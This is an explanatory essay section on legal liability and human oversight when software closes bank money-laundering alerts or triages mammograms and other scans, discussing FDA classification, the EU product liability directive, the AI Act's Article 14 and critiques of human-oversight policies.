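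None of these texts bans a bank from letting software close alerts, but they also don't excuse the bank if it had reason to suspect a customer whose alert the software closed. To defend itself, the bank would need to show how it tested the software and what random audits of the closed alerts found. A vendor's assurance that the product is accurate would be much weaker evidence, because accuracy depends on the bank's customers and threshold.

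In most hospitals, a radiologist still reads the scans that the software did not flag, and so can still face a negligence claim. The first experiment gives no good evidence that an all-clear from the software would reassure a jury, though it may do so a little. If the hospital lets software clear scans without a reader, anyone seeking to assign liability has to look to the hospital and the software's maker. In the EU, that arrangement might also fall under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, because a wrong all-clear can seriously affect a woman's health.

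A product liability claim concerns a defect in the product, not a doctor's carelessness. A missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, because software with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works as advertised. A patient would have a better case if the software caught far fewer cancers than its maker claimed, or if the maker knew it did badly on certain images and failed to warn hospitals. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error. Courts in Britain and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to the 2020 paper *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*.

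How US regulators classify the software also affects such claims. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. ImageChecker went through the strict class III approval process in 1998. The FDA put triage and notification software in class II in 2018 and moved detection software there in 2020. A maker of class II software usually must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

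Lighter regulation leaves device makers more exposed to lawsuits. The US Supreme Court has held that strict class III approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe, while clearance based on equivalence to an existing device generally does not. Makers of triage software can still argue that it only changes the order of scans and that a radiologist has to read each one. That is a good defence when the radiologist overlooked a tumour, but it is weak when the patient was harmed by waiting too long for the scan to be read.

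The EU is making it easier to bring claims against software makers. Its new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it could help a patient whose cancer the software missed but not a customer who lost a bank account.

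Makers may bear more responsibility as their software takes over more of the work. El‐Sayed and colleagues suggest that makers of software that approves normal examinations on its own may need malpractice insurance. They give the example of Digital Diagnostics, whose software screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Insurance seems a sensible condition for letting software clear mammograms as well, because an insurer would have its own reasons to ask how many cancers the software misses.

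### A flag left waiting

When a flag waits too long, the reviewer is usually not to blame. If alerts arrive faster than staff can clear them, as in the earlier example of a bank with a growing backlog, no analyst can prevent the delay by working more carefully. The delay won't show up as a missed filing deadline, because the filing period starts only after the review.

US examiners expect banks to review alerts promptly, so a backlog can count against a bank even if it files every report by the deadline. A regulator would want to know when managers learned of the backlog and what they did about it. In a hospital, time stamps would show whether an urgent scan waited because the software ranked it too low, nobody was on duty, or a radiologist skipped it. Of these, only skipping the scan is clearly the radiologist's mistake.

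### What Europe's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

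The rule does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads or sorts scans | Usually, as a medical device that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
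| Fraud detection in a bank | No, if that is its main purpose | – |
| Money-laundering alerts | Not ordinarily | – |

The last two rows have different explanations. The act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that the Commission read this exception narrowly in its May 2026 draft guidelines and did not extend it to money-laundering checks. Even without the exception, software for these checks is mostly not high-risk, because it doesn't assess creditworthiness. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, it would be high-risk if the bank also intended to use it to assess creditworthiness.

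Public benefits get stricter treatment. In one example, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a human case handler makes the decision, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal. A laundering alert can do much the same to a bank customer, so the stricter treatment comes from the act's list of high-risk uses, not from how the software works.

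The dates in the table also have large exceptions. A system already on the market before its date can stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly, and hospitals can keep buying new copies of the same model. A maker might therefore keep selling an old version to avoid the new duties, even if a better one would miss fewer cancers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law, including medical device law, gives equal protection and can replace parts of the act. The Commission could limit Article 14 as part of this.

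The July regulation also weakened the training duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 14 has a similar gap. It requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not protect them, since wrong advice misled even doctors with AI training. A hospital could warn its radiologists about the bias and give them an override button, but leave them far too little time to heed the warning or use the button.

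### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where operators who had struggled to understand what their machines were doing took much of the blame.

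In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the promise of a human check can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

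Both objections have a good reply. A named person with enough time, the right information and the power to overrule the algorithm can improve decisions, and gives people harmed by those decisions somebody to appeal to. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, sending some cases to a radiologist along with the software's opinion gave clearly better results than the radiologist or the software achieved alone. Removing the person because oversight sometimes fails would lose that gain.

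The juror experiments partly support Elish's worry. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the software had been right, even though a radiologist has to dismiss many false flags to do the job properly. But the experiments gave them nobody else to blame. In the bank cases, blame instead reached the people with control, because documents showed who had made the decision. FinCEN penalised U.S. Bank and an executive who had power over its alert caps, while the record reflected well on the subordinates who had warned about the caps. Without those warnings, it would have been much easier to fault investigators for missing cases they had never received.

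Green's objection is harder to answer, because the law seldom requires proof that oversight works. Article 14 requires the software to be designed so that people can override it, but a hospital could meet that requirement without measuring how often its radiologists catch the software's mistakes. A test with planted errors would provide some of the missing evidence. Until a hospital or bank has such evidence, it should not count the reviewer as a safeguard when deciding how much software error to accept.

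The bank customers who may most need someone to appeal to also have no one. The EU's right to an explanation doesn't cover reports of suspicious activity, and US law protects banks from lawsuits over them. Keeping the reports secret makes sense, because a money launderer who learned of one could move the money, but it also prevents honest customers from correcting mistakes. Letting an independent official check the file on the customer's behalf would help without warning launderers.

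A reviewer's control over a decision depends partly on how much time they have to make it. Suppose a bank expects an analyst to close 60 alerts in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, which allows seven and a half minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the analyst can properly check at most 22 alerts and has to skip steps on the rest or leave them unread. If the log recorded only the analyst's name and decision, a missed money launderer would look like the result of the analyst's carelessness. If it also recorded the quota, the time spent and the manager who set the target, an investigator could see that the bank's mistake was to set a quota that left too little time for proper checks.
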